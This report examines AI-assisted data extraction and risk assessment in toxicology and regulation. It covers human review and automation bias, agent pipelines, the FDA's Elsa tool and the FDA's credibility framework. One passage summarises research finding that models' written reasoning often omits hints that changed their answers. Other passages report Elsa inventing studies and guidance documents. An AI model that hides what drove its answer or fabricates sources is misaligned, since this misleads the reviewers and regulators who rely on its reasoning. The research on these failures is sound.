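Making a model's output repeatable can also hide a useful warning. The assistant answered 50 seven times, 5 twice and 500 once, and that disagreement gave the assessor a reason to open the report. At temperature zero, with the rounding problem solved, she would have seen only 50. She can get a repeatable value from one run at temperature zero and a confidence score from ten sampled runs, and log all eleven.

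Repetition is more useful for finding the cause of a mistake. If developers change the prompt and the value for report 412 changes from 50 to 5, they can attribute the change to the new prompt only if the old prompt would have produced 50 again.

### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. For report 412, these might read, "Table 6 lists the doses. The highest dose without effects is 50." The model generates this text in the same way as the rest of its output, and the text can leave out something that influenced the answer, even though it looks like the explanation the manufacturer wants.

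*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that changed their answer. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option, and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning argued for the chosen option without mentioning the hint.

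Both models are now old, so these percentages don't apply to 2026 models. Planted hints are also an unusual test. Written steps are probably a better guide when the model can't reach the answer without them, as when DeepSeek-R1 spells out a word to count its letters. But still no one can guarantee a complete and accurate account of the model's computation.

An audit trail doesn't fill this gap. Ojewale and colleagues note that it shows the order of events without showing that one caused another.

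The authority should still store the written reasoning, because it can help locate a mistake. If the reasoning mentions the column for concentration in feed, the assessor knows where to look. But the authority should defend the value of 5 by pointing to table 6 and page 41, which the manufacturer's toxicologists can read.

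## Do human reviewers catch the errors that remain?

In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited a company in Michigan that made homeopathic remedies for shingles and genital herpes. The company told them it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production records, which set out how to make each batch. The inspectors found that it had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, as the law requires. The company said it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

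In its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2 April 2026), FDA faulted the company for failing to check whether documents it had drafted with AI were accurate and complied with manufacturing rules. This violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures. FDA did not object to drafting with AI, but if the company resumes production, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

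An FDA warning letter about herpes products was the agency's fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The case is extreme, since inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, but FDA's position applies to careful companies too. Michael Davis, acting director of the agency's drug centre, has said that the reviewer must be an expert and that FDA will treat over-reliance on AI as a violation. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports his remarks and raises the question of how much review is enough. FDA's letter doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer has to catch, and the share that reviewers catch in experiments varies widely.

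### When the advice is wrong

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An assessor who accepts 50 for report 412 with table 6 in front of her makes an error of commission. The Michigan company made an error of omission when it skipped process validation because its AI agent hadn't prompted it. In a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey traced such errors to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

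Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

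Errors in a language model's suggestions can also mislead physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis assessed six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group's suggestions were free of errors, and the researchers had inserted serious errors into the other group's. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without suggestions, so part of the gap may be due to correct suggestions helping the first group.

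Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each physician's answer before and after the advice. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an answer from a language model with its cited sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so on average the advice helped. What they did when they disagreed with the model depended heavily on the citations:

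| | A citation seemed to support the model's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the physicians themselves decided which citations were supportive, so those already inclined to accept the model's answer may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the result is a reason for caution about relying on source spans. The assessor who looks up 50 in table 6 will find it there, which may make her more confident in the wrong value than if the assistant had cited nothing.

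In other studies, reviewers caught many errors. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* tested a program that extracts data from eye patients' records, a task much like the assessor's. The program alone was right on 96.5% of the simplest items, and people working with its output were right on 98.9%. On the hardest items, such as complications after surgery, human review raised accuracy from 92.6% to 95.6%. If the reviewers introduced no errors of their own, they removed about 69% of the program's errors on the simple items and 40% on the hard ones. People who read the charts without the program were right 82.3% of the time overall.

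In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model usually identified its hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it can't include hallucinations they didn't notice.

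### How confident an explanation sounds

Reviewers often have only the model's wording to judge how sure it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this misleads people. Members of the public saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

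The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. Their estimates were also much worse calibrated, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. So the models' token probabilities contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

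In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right (their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest). Asking for a fuller explanation can therefore increase a reviewer's trust in an answer without helping her judge whether it is right.

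Both gaps narrowed when the model's wording matched its confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when confidence was low. This estimate comes from selecting the matching cases in the second experiment. But the matched wording did not improve the participants' own answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. The models in the study are now old, but the participants' lack of knowledge doesn't depend on the model.

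An expert who can open the source is better placed to catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

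This is the best evidence here that showing uncertainty improves professionals' decisions, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the improvement. The light would also be green if all three models made the same mistake.

### Twenty wrong values among 1,000

Suppose the assistant gets 20 of the assessor's 1,000 values wrong. If she reviews them all and catches half of the errors, 10 remain and accuracy rises from 98% to 99%. But if the value for report 412 is one of the 20, she still has an even chance of setting the wrong exposure limit. She also finds only one error per hundred values, so most of her work seems pointless.

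She can catch more by taking longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent researcher's paper on the time that AI saves, borrows a formula from wartime research on searching for targets:

chance of finding an error = 1 − exp(−minutes spent / *κ*)

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With *κ* at 5 minutes, as in Lijo's example, her review would go like this:

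| Minutes per value | Hours for 1,000 values | Errors left of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 58 | 10 |
| 6.9 | 116 | 5 |
| 10.4 | 173 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 | 250 | 1 |

Each halving of the remaining errors takes another 58 hours. This estimate is optimistic, because the formula holds only if she searches as well in the last hour as in the first and can recognise every error. If she misreads the table's columns the same way the assistant did, more time won't help her find that error.

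### Why reviewers relax

Psychologists have long known that people who watch for a rare signal miss more of them as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts. Tiredness is only part of the explanation, because it can also be sensible to check less when errors are rare. In Lijo's model, the checking time that minimises total cost is

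minutes = *κ* × ln(error rate / threshold), with threshold = *κ* / (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing one)

Checking isn't worth the time when the error rate is below the threshold. If a missed error causes 600 minutes of later work and a fix takes 10, the threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. The assessor should spend about 16 minutes on each value if the assistant gets 20% of them wrong, and about 4 minutes if it gets 2% wrong. Either way, 0.85% of the values will still be wrong after checking, or 8 or 9 in 1,000. On this model, a more accurate assistant saves her time but doesn't reduce the errors that remain until its own error rate falls below the threshold.

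The result depends on how much harm a missed error does, measured here in hours, and ten hours is far too low for a faulty exposure limit. If the figure is 1,000 hours, the reviewer should spend about 27 minutes on each value, and she would have less than a one-in-ten chance of missing anything. A reviewer will check much less if her employer counts her minutes but never learns how much harm her missed errors do.

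Misplaced trust has a similar effect. After several hundred correct values, the assessor may believe that the assistant errs in 0.2% of cases when the true rate is 2%. Because 0.2% is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, she would stop checking, and all 20 errors would remain. Lijo tested this prediction with an AI model as the reviewer. When he told the model that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when he gave it the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently.

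*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with AI users and an experiment with 36 participants. One interviewee described examining a system's work closely at first, then handing the work over once the system seemed to be doing a good job. In the experiment, a coding agent wrote some programs that were correct, some that visibly failed, and some with a defect that the available tests did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread the evidence of a defect. They often felt highly confident even when they missed these defects, so a reviewer's confidence is not a reliable sign that she has checked well.

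Rare errors don't always do much damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an image-reading model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 cases (2.3%), close to the rate in the assessor's example. Only 12 cases met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That figure measures harm, not how many of the 120 errors the pathologists recognised.

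### The time that review takes

Even if the assistant extracts a value in a second, the assessor still needs minutes to check it. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a test in which two researchers extracted data from clinical trial publications. Without AI, they took 113.9 seconds per item and were right 80% of the time. With an AI's suggestions to check, they took 83.3 seconds and were right 85% of the time. The suggestions reduced their time by about 27%, but this is a rough estimate because only two people took part.

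The same limit applies to other professional work. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of such work, it wrote that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper reports a speed gain of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert has reviewed each output and redone the failures. He calculates that review alone would cap the gain at 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never failed. Newer models need fewer corrections, but they can't raise that cap unless their outputs are also quicker to check. A source span that takes the assessor straight to the right row and column heading could therefore save her more time than a more accurate model.

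### Planting known errors

An authority can measure its reviewers by planting errors in the list and counting how many they find. If the assessor finds half of the planted errors and 10 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, and about 10 remain. In general,

real errors left ≈ real errors found × (1 − share of planted errors found) / share of planted errors found

The estimate is rough when few errors are planted. A reviewer who finds 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from 27% to 73%, which would leave about 4 to 27 real errors undetected. If the reviewer finds 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%.

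The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, such as a feed concentration entered as a dose. Errors of omission need their own tests. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best caught 71, and all seven errors that every system missed were deletions of information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but a test of human reviewers should, because a reviewer who rejects every value will find every planted error.

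Draft EU rules would have drug makers monitor how well people review AI outputs, and planting errors is a direct way to do this. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, but this is less certain. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things, but the interviews did not show how long such an effect lasts. The authority must also log every planted error and remove it afterwards, or the test could corrupt the exposure limit.

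### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Writing down her own value first stops a reviewer from copying the assistant's, but she can still abandon a right answer when she sees a wrong one. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had all committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the model's mistake, they gave up a correct answer.

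The order in which reviewers consult an AI and form their own opinion may matter less than one would expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion, and both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources. But the trial did not show that physicians and AI together did better than the AI alone.

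Judging first has a clearer benefit in data extraction, where the assistant serves as a second reader. In the study of eye patients' records, when the program and the first human reviewer disagreed about complications after surgery, the program was right in 78% of cases. Two separate readings expose such disagreements, which someone can then settle by checking the source. But the reviewer has to do the whole extraction herself, so the assistant improves accuracy without saving time. The assessor could reserve this method for doubtful values and a random sample of the others.

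### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Suppose a program uses confidence scores and automatic checks to pick out 100 doubtful values, and these include 15 of the 20 errors. About one of these values in seven is wrong, compared with one in fifty on the whole list, which should help the assessor stay alert. If she spends the same 58 hours on these 100 values, she has 35 minutes for each. By Lijo's formula she would catch nearly all 15 errors, leaving the 5 in the values she never sees. Reviewing the whole list in the same time would leave 10.

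If the authority uses the shorter list to save time instead, the reviewer spends 3.5 minutes on each value and finishes in about 6 hours. She catches 7 or 8 of the errors and misses 12 or 13. This takes a tenth of the work and leaves only slightly more errors, which may be acceptable for a reading list but not for an exposure limit.

Human review depends on how well the program picks out the errors, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that the first system needed about a third more review.

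## How do complete systems perform in scientific and regulatory work?

A regulated decision depends on a chain of steps: finding studies, choosing among them, extracting the values, judging how reliable each study is and turning the result into a recommendation. Tests of single steps don't show how well the whole chain works. *Evidence-based AI* (Luechtefeld and Hartung, 2026) describes the fullest published design for giving this work to AI agents, called the Evidence-based Agent Stack.

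The design follows the systematic review, a method from medicine in which reviewers set the question and the rules for choosing studies before they search, then record each later step so others can check it. In the stack, nine agents each do one part of the work and leave a record, and the next agent may start only if that record meets conditions people set in advance.

| Agent | Task | Records it must leave |
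|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Turns the question into fixed rules before screening begins | Protocol, criteria for including studies, ranked outcomes, analysis plan, log of deviations |
| Retrieval | Searches only the collections named in advance | Search log, retrieved passages, duplicates removed, corpus version |
| Screening | Applies the criteria and gives a reason for each exclusion | Log of inclusions and exclusions, counts at each stage, conflicts and how people settled them |
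| Extraction | Copies values into a fixed form | Table of values with a source link for each, definitions of the fields, log of unit conversions |
| Risk of bias | Judges how far flaws in a study could distort its result | A judgement with reasons and passages for each kind of flaw, plan for testing their effect |
| Synthesis | Combines the results, with statistics if the studies are similar enough | Table of effects, statistical model, measures of disagreement between studies |
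| Mechanism | Sets out how the chemical could cause the harm | Causal diagram, assumptions, evidence for each link, alternative models |
| Uncertainty | Rates and explains the doubts about each conclusion | Uncertainty register, notes on how doubts carry over to later steps |
| Evidence to decision | Turns the rated evidence into a recommendation | Recommendation with its certainty, list of trade-offs, log of dissent |

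If the assessor's authority used the stack and the extraction agent returned 50 for report 412, a toxicologist who read the log of unit conversions might notice that the agent had copied a feed concentration without converting it to a dose. If the screening agent wrongly excluded report 412, no later agent would receive it, and people could discover the mistake only by reading the log of exclusions.

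### Fourteen conditions for continuing

Luechtefeld and Hartung list 14 controls, and failing any of them should stop the work. Four apply before the agents start. The team has to declare the context of use, lock the protocol, fix the corpus and search settings, and record the version of every model, prompt and tool.

Five more requirements apply while the agents work. Every extracted value needs a link to its source span, and when a value is missing, the extraction agent has to write "not reported" instead of guessing. Judgements about bias need reasons and supporting passages. The text has to separate findings from inferences, and each key conclusion needs a statement of its uncertainty, which may be "unable to conclude".

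The other five concern the decision and the system's later use. Readers must be able to trace the recommendation to the evidence and the trade-offs, and people must sign off high-impact outputs at fixed points. Developers must test the system on data they held back during development. Operators must monitor its performance for changes and control who can see the data.

Most of these controls check that a record exists, not that it is correct. The provenance control requires source links for 95% to 100% of the extracted numbers. At the lower figure, 50 of the assessor's 1,000 values could have no source, although the same article requires "no untraceable claims". A wrong value of 50 would pass if it had a link to the feed column in table 6. The testing control names suitable measures, such as exact matches for numbers and recall for screening (here, the share of relevant studies that the agent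 keeps). It sets no minimum for either, so an authority would have to choose its own.

### A design without a test

Luechtefeld and Hartung's article is a perspective, and they did not test the whole stack. They call Sysrev an "existence proof" that software can run a systematic review. On this platform, people label documents, two reviewers can judge the same document, and an administrator settles conflicts. Sysrev therefore supports the part of the design that depends on human reviewers, but it provides little evidence about how nine agents would perform in sequence.

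Luechtefeld works for the company Insilica and is an author of the 2021 Sysrev paper that the article cites. He and Hartung also helped write the validation scheme that the article recommends. These interests are a good reason to want an independent test of the design, though they don't make it wrong, and most of its parts come from long-established review practice.

Such a test would be expensive, because each case is an entire assessment. If an authority ran the stack on 20 randomly chosen past assessments and it reached a sound exposure limit every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

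### How errors accumulate

If each of the nine agents is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is

0.98⁹ ≈ 0.83

About one run in six would therefore contain an error, even though each agent looks reliable by itself. For the whole chain to be right 99% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. Some errors are harmless, such as keeping an irrelevant study that a later agent ignores, but losing or misreading report 412 is enough to make the exposure limit wrong.

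A gate is a check that a person or program makes before the next agent starts. This table shows what gates can achieve if someone corrects every error they catch:

| Arrangement | Chance that no error remains |
|---|---|
| No checks | 83% |
| One check at the end that catches 30% of faulty runs | 88% |
| A gate after each agent that catches 80% of its errors | 96% |
| The same gates, but they share 60% of the agents' mistakes and catch only a tenth of those | 89% |

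A single check at the end would have to catch 80% of faulty runs to match the nine gates. That is much harder, because a reviewer can spot a wrong dose more easily by comparing it with table 6 than by reading a finished recommendation. Luechtefeld and Hartung warn that a long chain can hide where uncertainty entered, and that a faulty workflow can still look consistent.

Gates also interrupt good work. If each gate wrongly stops 5% of correct outputs, together they will interrupt 37% of error-free runs.

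In practice, the agents' errors are rarely independent. Nine agents that run on the same language model may share a misreading, and a bad scan can cause errors at several steps. Errors that coincide spoil fewer runs. If all nine agents failed on the same 2% of runs, 98% of runs would be free of errors, compared with 82% if their errors never coincided. But shared errors make the gates less effective, as the last row of the table shows, because a gate that runs on the same model tends to accept the mistakes it should catch.

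The 98% may also be too high. Developers often measure an agent on clean input, but in the chain it has to work with whatever the previous agent produced.

### Tuning prompts on the test set

Developers usually improve an agent by repeatedly rewording its prompt and running it on a few reports. If they then publish its accuracy on the same reports, the figure will be too high, because they have selected the prompt that happens to suit those reports.

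Suppose that 20 prompts each give the right answer 90% of the time, and that the developers try each of them on 50 reports. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 97% on average, by luck. The prompts will probably fail on some of the same reports, which makes this inflation smaller but doesn't remove it. On new reports, the winning prompt will be right 90% of the time.

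The remedy is to set some reports aside until the prompt, the extraction form and the search settings are final. Luechtefeld and Hartung treat all three as part of the model under test. They draw on a 2025 paper about data extraction in toxicology, in which Schmidt and colleagues warn that results vary widely in small studies. Schmidt and colleagues also note that accuracy can change slightly between runs in ways that no setting controls, so a single test run may not be enough.

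According to Luechtefeld and Hartung, toxicology lacks shared test sets for extracting data from studies and for judging their risk of bias, so claims about different systems are hard to compare. They also report that adherence to reporting standards appears to be declining as more researchers use language models for extraction. In some studies with good labelled data, smaller models that don't generate text did better than large language models. An authority that tests an expensive assistant should therefore also test a simpler program on the same reports.

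### Screening and data extraction

Screening needs very high recall because no later step can restore a study that the screener discards. Suppose a search returns 20,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. A screening agent with 95% recall discards 50 relevant documents, and report 412 has a 5% chance of being one of them.

To show that its recall is above 95%, the agent would have to keep all of 59 randomly chosen relevant studies. Only one document in twenty is relevant, so toxicologists would have to read about 1,180 documents to find that many.

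Some of the most useful comparisons for data extraction come from medicine. In the tests on eye patients' records and clinical trial publications, people who worked with an AI's output were right more often than those who worked without it. These results are good evidence for using an assistant alongside a human reader, but they don't show that it could extract doses from old toxicology reports by itself, because the documents and typical mistakes are different.

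In *Building trust in the integration of artificial intelligence into chemical risk assessment*, a paper on a 2024 workshop, Gant, Boxall and colleagues (2026) report that companies, universities and governments already use similar methods to extract data from scientific papers. A program converts each paper to plain text and extracts its tables and images separately. A language model then fills in a structured form from the text, and a person checks the result. Separating the tables from the text could help with report 412 if the program kept the column headings, but could cause the original mistake if it lost them.

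There is less reason to trust models to judge the quality of studies. In the test on research about microbes and cancer, each model missed nearly all the contradictions that a human evaluator had found. Luechtefeld and Hartung want AI to draft judgements about bias, check them for consistency and link them to evidence, but not to make the final judgement.

### Setting an exposure limit with ChatGPT

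Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, describe a case close to the assessor's. Their working group, which includes toxicologists from drug companies, consultancies and an Italian public health institute, used mainly ChatGPT to help derive a limit for acetyl tributyl citrate, a chemical that makes plastics flexible. The limit was a permitted daily exposure, the amount a person can take in every day without expected harm. In its usual form, the calculation is

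permitted daily exposure = highest harmless dose × body weight / product of the safety factors

The safety factors can allow for the length of the study as well as differences between species and among people. Suppose rats tolerated 100 milligrams per kilogram a day, a person weighs 50 kilograms, and the factors for species, people and study length are 5, 10 and 5. The limit is then 100 × 50 / 250 = 20 milligrams a day. If another toxicologist considers the study long enough to justify a factor of 2 for its length, the limit rises to 50 milligrams a day, although both toxicologists used the same dose from the same report.

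Bassan and colleagues found that ChatGPT could help to sort literature, extract study details and summarise evidence, but that its outputs varied. They attribute the variation to random sampling, the models' limitations and the task itself, since experts can reach different but defensible limits. If one run gives an authority 20 milligrams and the next gives 50, it therefore can't assume that either is a hallucination and has to find the step where the runs diverged. This is easier in the workflow that the working group proposes, which separates searching, extraction and summarising and leaves interpretation to people.

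Bassan and colleagues say that the case study was not a validation exercise, and one chemical is too few to estimate an error rate. They cite hallucination rates near 1% for narrow tasks with structured outputs and expert review. If that rate applied to the assessor's list of 1,000 values, about 10 would be wrong. Because the rate comes from work that experts had reviewed, it doesn't measure how well a model performs alone.

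### Models that predict toxicity

Other systems predict toxicity directly instead of reading reports. In *AI snake oil?*, Hartung, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of these systems ranges from modest when screening new chemicals to strong on narrow questions with carefully prepared data. Current models for liver injury often sort compounds into harmful and harmless without considering the dose. Such a model can help a company choose which compound to develop, but it cannot set an exposure limit.

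Test sets can be small, as they were for AnimalGAN, a model that generates artificial blood-test results for rats. Its developers trained it on 110 substances, tested it on 28 others, and then generated results for another 28 from a second database. Gant and colleagues report that these last results were indistinguishable from real ones, which is encouraging because the data came from outside the original database. Even if all 28 matched perfectly, the model could still fail on about 10% of similar substances.

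### Finding the side effects of drugs

MALADE is a group of agents that search documents for links between drugs and adverse events. Choi and colleagues published it in 2024 and compared its results with a reference table of such links from the OMOP project. Luechtefeld and Hartung report that it achieved an AUROC of 0.90, which means it ranked a real link above a false one 90% of the time.

That is a good ranking, but how useful it is depends on how rare real side effects are. Suppose a safety office scores 10,000 combinations of a drug and an event, and 100 of them are real side effects. With a typical cut-off, a system this accurate would find about 82 of the real ones and wrongly flag about 1,800 others (if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width), so about one flag in 23 would be right. The office could use the flags to decide what to investigate first, but not to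 change a drug's warning label.

A reference table also contains only links that experts have already settled, but a safety office most needs to detect new ones. A more informative test would give the agents only documents from before a certain date and count how many later-confirmed side effects they identified.

### Elsa, the FDA's assistant

The FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff, on 2 June 2025. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some employees found its answers accurate and others found errors. Later that month, the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when it works on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. He later clarified that it could hallucinate like any other model when staff used it without a document library (RAPS, *FDA*, 2025). His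 claim about document work was still too strong, because a model can cite a real document that doesn't support its statement.

Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* summarises a July 2025 CNN report based on interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Three had found Elsa, the agency's generative AI, helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said that it generated fake studies. One employee told CNN that anything "you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025).

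A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents. One was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for it.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said he had not heard these concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and had relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. But a department spokesperson wrote to NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate", and that the FDA had therefore introduced guardrails, disclaimers and training. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that Walsh also acknowledged that Elsa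 could invent things.

None of these accounts includes an error rate, and a few anecdotes aren't enough to estimate one. RAPS reported that about 6,000 employees were using Elsa each week in June 2025. If each asked ten questions a week and one answer in 1,000 contained an invented source, there would still be 60 such answers a week.

In 2025, the reviewer complained to NOTUS that Elsa had no access to agency files. In May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data. Staff can now search these sources without uploading documents to each chat, convert scans into text and build their own agents. Better access to real documents should reduce the number of invented ones, but it also exposes Elsa to the retrieval errors that any such system can make, and errors can accumulate when staff use agents.

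The FDA says human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", but it gives no figure for how many errors they find. Hartung and colleagues say Elsa needs performance monitoring, among other things.

Makary and Walsh have both left the agency. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that such departures had raised questions about the future of its AI programme. The FDA has since created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. In November, it announced two councils to oversee its use of the technology, which employees may use in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, as National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods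 Program* (2026) reports. (Under an executive order from September, federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence".)

The health department has published some figures for another tool, which proposes what to black out before records go to the public. In one test, the tool made 148,813 redactions on 13,089 pages in about eight hours, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. The department reports an error rate below 5%, but it is unclear whether this counts wrong redactions, missed ones or faulty records. Human analysts approve every suggestion, which would take about 207 hours at five seconds per redaction. They would also have to look for private details the tool missed.

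### Which tasks the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for extracting data into a fixed form, provided a person checks each important value against its source. An authority can also reasonably use these systems to find candidate studies, draft summaries and decide which drug safety signals to examine first. In these tasks, a person can correct a false statement or discard a false lead before it does harm. Omissions are harder to notice, so the authority should have people read a random sample of the documents the system rejected.

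The evidence doesn't support letting an agent exclude studies, rate their quality or choose the safety factors without human review. It also doesn't support letting a chain of agents go from a question to an exposure limit unattended, because nobody has shown how often the Evidence-based Agent Stack would reach a sound limit. Gant and colleagues write that in every application of AI that has gained acceptance in chemical risk assessment so far, the software only processes data and people make the decisions.

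An authority can also run a system alongside its normal process without using the results. Hartung and colleagues recommend this "shadow mode" for computer-generated control groups in animal studies until tests show the results are equivalent to those from live animals. For an exposure limit, the assessor would finish her own assessment first and then compare it with the system's, including which studies each had excluded.

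## Which uses of AI do regulators allow, and on what evidence?

Before an organisation moves a system from shadow mode into real use, it has to know what evidence a regulator will accept. In January 2025, the FDA proposed deciding this separately for each use, according to its risk. Six months later, European inspectors proposed keeping language models out of critical steps in medicines manufacturing. Both proposals are still drafts. They concern medicines, so neither would apply to the assessor's exposure limit, but her case still shows how they would work.

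### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) addresses companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as office work (such as drafting a submission) that can't affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

The FDA doesn't propose to approve models in general. A company has to show that a model is credible for one context of use, which means collecting evidence that justifies trust in its performance there. The draft sets out seven steps. The toxicology details are invented:

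1. Define the question. Which of the 1,000 studies gives the lowest reliable harmless dose, and what is that dose?
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question. The assistant extracts one dose from each report, and nobody else reads the reports.
3. Assess the model risk, which here is high.
4. Plan how to establish credibility. The authority will test the assistant on 300 randomly chosen reports that its developers never used, and it fixes the pass mark in advance.
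5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any deviations from the plan, such as 12 reports that the testers left out because nobody could read them.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

Suppose the assistant gets 6 of the 300 values wrong, so about 20 of the 1,000 are probably wrong. The FDA lists five ways forward when the evidence falls short. The authority could add other evidence, for example by having toxicologists read the reports too; test more rigorously or give the developers more data; add controls such as the recomputed dose; try a different kind of model; or reject or revise the context of use, perhaps by using the assistant only to decide which reports to read first.

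### How two ratings make up the model risk

Model risk in step 3 combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of a bad outcome from a wrong decision. The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model, so adding other evidence can lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating.

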